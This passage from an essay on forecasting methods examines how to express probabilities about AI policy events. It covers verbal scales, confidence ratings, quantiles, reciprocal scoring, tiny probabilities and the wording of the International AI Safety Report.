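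Rounding forecasts to the official American scale lost very little information, less than 2% even for superforecasters. But this calculation assumes that readers convert each word back into the middle of its band. Since readers often misunderstand the words, they probably lose much more information than analysts do by rounding.

Participants in the Good Judgment Project rarely tried to be very exact, since about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. They made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and nobody has shown that the difference between 30% and 35% means anything in a forecast of AI politics in 2035.

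Forecasters can use numbers to state their uncertainty without making them look like measurements. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put a score out of ten beside its verbal judgments from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might seem to come from a scientific calculation, but they got used to the scores.

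### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), with five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true number could be higher or lower.

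People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. That is another reason to use numbers. However, the experiments were about present facts, such as how many people were out of work, rather than predictions, so they do not show what happens to trust when a forecaster gives an AI bill a 70% chance of passing and it fails.

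### Two kinds of 50%

A probability does not show how good the evidence for it is, so some institutions add a rating of analytic confidence. British analysts rate theirs high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The IPCC rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combines the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues say these levels should not be interpreted as probabilities.

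People still confuse confidence with likelihood. A US intelligence assessment from January 2017 concluded that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. As Friedman and colleagues point out, the assessment included a scale of probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely to be true or thought the evidence was weaker. To try to prevent one source of confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

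Under the IPCC's stricter rules, writers should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that. Most forecasts of political reactions to transformative AI would then have no number. That would prevent false precision, but officials would still have to judge the odds, so a number with a clear statement of low confidence seems more useful.

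The distinction matters most at 50%. Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, but survey respondents often use 50% that way, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999).

Suppose two forecasters each give a state's next AI bill a 50% chance of becoming law. The first has studied 98 similar bills, of which 49 passed. The second knows nothing about the state and considers every possible passage rate equally likely. After seeing k bills pass out of n, someone who started with no information should put the chance of the next one at

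(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 50/100 for the first forecaster and 1/2 for the second. For a single bet on the next bill, the two forecasts are equally good. But if the next three bills all pass, the first forecaster should move to 53/103, or about 51%, and the second to 4/5, or 80%. If a company is relying on the second forecaster and can wait, it has good reason to, because that estimate could soon change a great deal.

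Forecasters can therefore convey how solid a probability is by saying what would change it. ODNI asks analysts to do this where appropriate, by naming indicators that would alter their judgments. The method also allows a check on consistency, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a government will restrict an AI release by 2030. They see a 30% chance that Congress will give an agency the power to block releases within a year, and would then raise their forecast to 80%. If x is their forecast in the case where Congress does not act, then

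0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × x = 0.50

so x is about 37%. Someone who said they would stay at 50% if Congress did nothing would be contradicting themselves. A reader also learns far more from "50% now, 80% if Congress acts, 37% if it does not" than from "50%, low confidence".

### One forecast in six formats

The table restates one forecast in each format. The forecast is the median estimate, from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, of when a major government will restrict an AI system's initial release. The panel gave no scenario weights or confidence rating, so those in the table are illustrative.

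| Format | The forecast restated | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words | There is a roughly even chance of a restriction by 2030 | Whether the forecaster means 45% or 55%, and what happens at other dates |
| Single probability | 50% by 2030 | Whether the risk comes early or late |
| Range | A 50% chance that the first restriction comes between 2028 and 2034 | Which years in the range are likelier, and how the other 50% divides between earlier and later |
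| Quantiles | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | How much of the last 25% is "never" |
| Weighted scenarios | By 2030: an order after a disaster, 10%; an order without one, 40%; voluntary restraint and no order, 35%; neither, 15% | When each would happen, and how sure the forecaster is of the weights |
| Probability with confidence | 50% by 2030. Confidence in this estimate is low | What evidence is missing, unless a further statement explains it |

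The verbal forecast depends heavily on the date. On all three official scales, a restriction is "unlikely" by 2028 and "likely" by 2034. By leaving out the year, a lobbyist could quote the panel accurately to reassure investors, and a campaigner could do so to alarm them.

Ranges are ambiguous in a different way. The range in the table consists of dates, but a forecaster could also give a range of probabilities, such as "30% to 70% by 2030". Readers would not know whether this was one person's uncertainty about the right probability or the spread of opinion on a panel. The quantiles avoid this problem and contain most of the timing information in the other formats. Unlike the weighted scenarios, though, they don't include causes. A government that wants to prevent a disaster needs to know how many of the expected restrictions would follow one.

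Low confidence seems the right rating by the British criteria. The information is poor because governments have hardly ever restricted an AI release. The subject is also volatile, as the US government's interventions in June 2026 showed.

All six versions also have a fault that no format can cure, because they start from medians, which can hide a sharp disagreement. Suppose a panel has three members, who expect a restriction by these dates:

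| Expert | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 2034 |
| B | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
| C | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Median | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |

The bottom row matches the real panel's forecast, but none of the three experts holds that view. A expects a restriction soon, B has serious doubts, and C is fairly sure it will come around 2030. An official who read only the medians would think the experts agreed on a moderate position. Publishing the range of individual answers next to the median would correct this with little extra work.

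### Forecasts that nobody can score for decades

Forecasters have a reason to be careful with a probability for 2030 because it will eventually be scored, but they lack that incentive when forecasting 2070. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, proposes rewarding forecasters, without waiting for the outcome, for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group that is trying to predict theirs. If the groups cannot communicate, the obvious answer for both to converge on is the one the evidence best supports. In a test on questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people under an ordinary scoring rule. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method for its long-range questions.

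Reciprocal scoring penalizes forecasters who know better than the crowd when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that the United States will nationalize an AI company by 2050, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecaster's answer and that median, the forecaster would expect a penalty of (0.30 − 0.10)², or 0.04, for answering honestly and none for answering 10%. Organizers can reduce the problem by asking for both the forecaster's own belief and their prediction of the group's median, but they can score only the prediction.

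The method also misses errors that both groups share. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did. Someone who had predicted that 2.3% figure would still have earned an excellent reciprocal score.

### Very small probabilities

Long-range questions are often about catastrophes or extreme political measures, and people give these very low probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% (one in 1,250) if progress is slow. If no such catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell whether 0.08% was a better forecast than 0.8%.

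People have little experience of very low probabilities and handle them badly. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans greatly overestimated how many people died of rare causes such as botulism and underestimated deaths from common diseases. Forecasters can also make low probabilities too low. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts in their data, so that anything below about 14% became 7%, ordinary forecasters' median Brier score improved slightly. Their median logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence more, improved by 7.5%. Superforecasters' scores got much worse, so their very low probabilities contained information, at least over a few months.

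A few careless answers can also distort an average. If 97% of respondents say 0.1% and the other 3% misread the question and say 50%, the average is about 1.6%, sixteen times what nearly everyone believes. The median stays at 0.1%, which is a good reason to prefer it here despite its faults.

Even a careful argument for a tiny probability may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an analyst's reasoning implies a 0.01% chance that the US government will seize an AI company this year, but there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and in that case the risk is 2%. The overall chance is

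0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%, eleven times the analyst's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong. A forecaster who gives one chance in 10,000 for a political event is therefore claiming to be almost infallible about politics, which no forecasting record supports.

Words are even less useful for describing low probabilities. British analysts would call both a 0.08% chance and a 4% chance "remote", though the second is 50 times the first and could justify 50 times the spending on precautions.

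### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on advanced AI. It resembles the IPCC's reports in purpose but has much less evidence to draw on. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The report says that some harms, including scams and fraud, are already happening, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited.

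The statements that Xavier cites describe the quality of the evidence, much like the IPCC's "limited evidence", without giving a likelihood. They are honest, and readers cannot easily mistake them for a 50% chance. But an official cannot tell from them whether to plan for a 2% risk or a 40% one. The official would have to get a number elsewhere, such as the expert panel's 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, and use the safety report to judge how much to trust it.

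A 2026 paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, is vaguer still. According to Xavier, it presents futures for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress, assigns them no probabilities, and says that current evidence cannot rule out any of them. In Kent's terms, each future is a bare "possible". Kent thought the word could alert readers to plan for something important, but warned that they would stop noticing it if analysts used it too often. Calling every scenario possible also gives a government no reason to prepare for one before another.

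The evidence dilemma would be easier to act on if it came with an estimate of when better evidence might arrive and a description of what that evidence would have to show. Waiting could be sensible if two more years of data would probably settle how much fraud AI causes, but it would gain little if the data would still be unclear in 2030. Without such indicators, governments can cite either the danger of delay or the danger of acting too soon, depending on whether they want to regulate.
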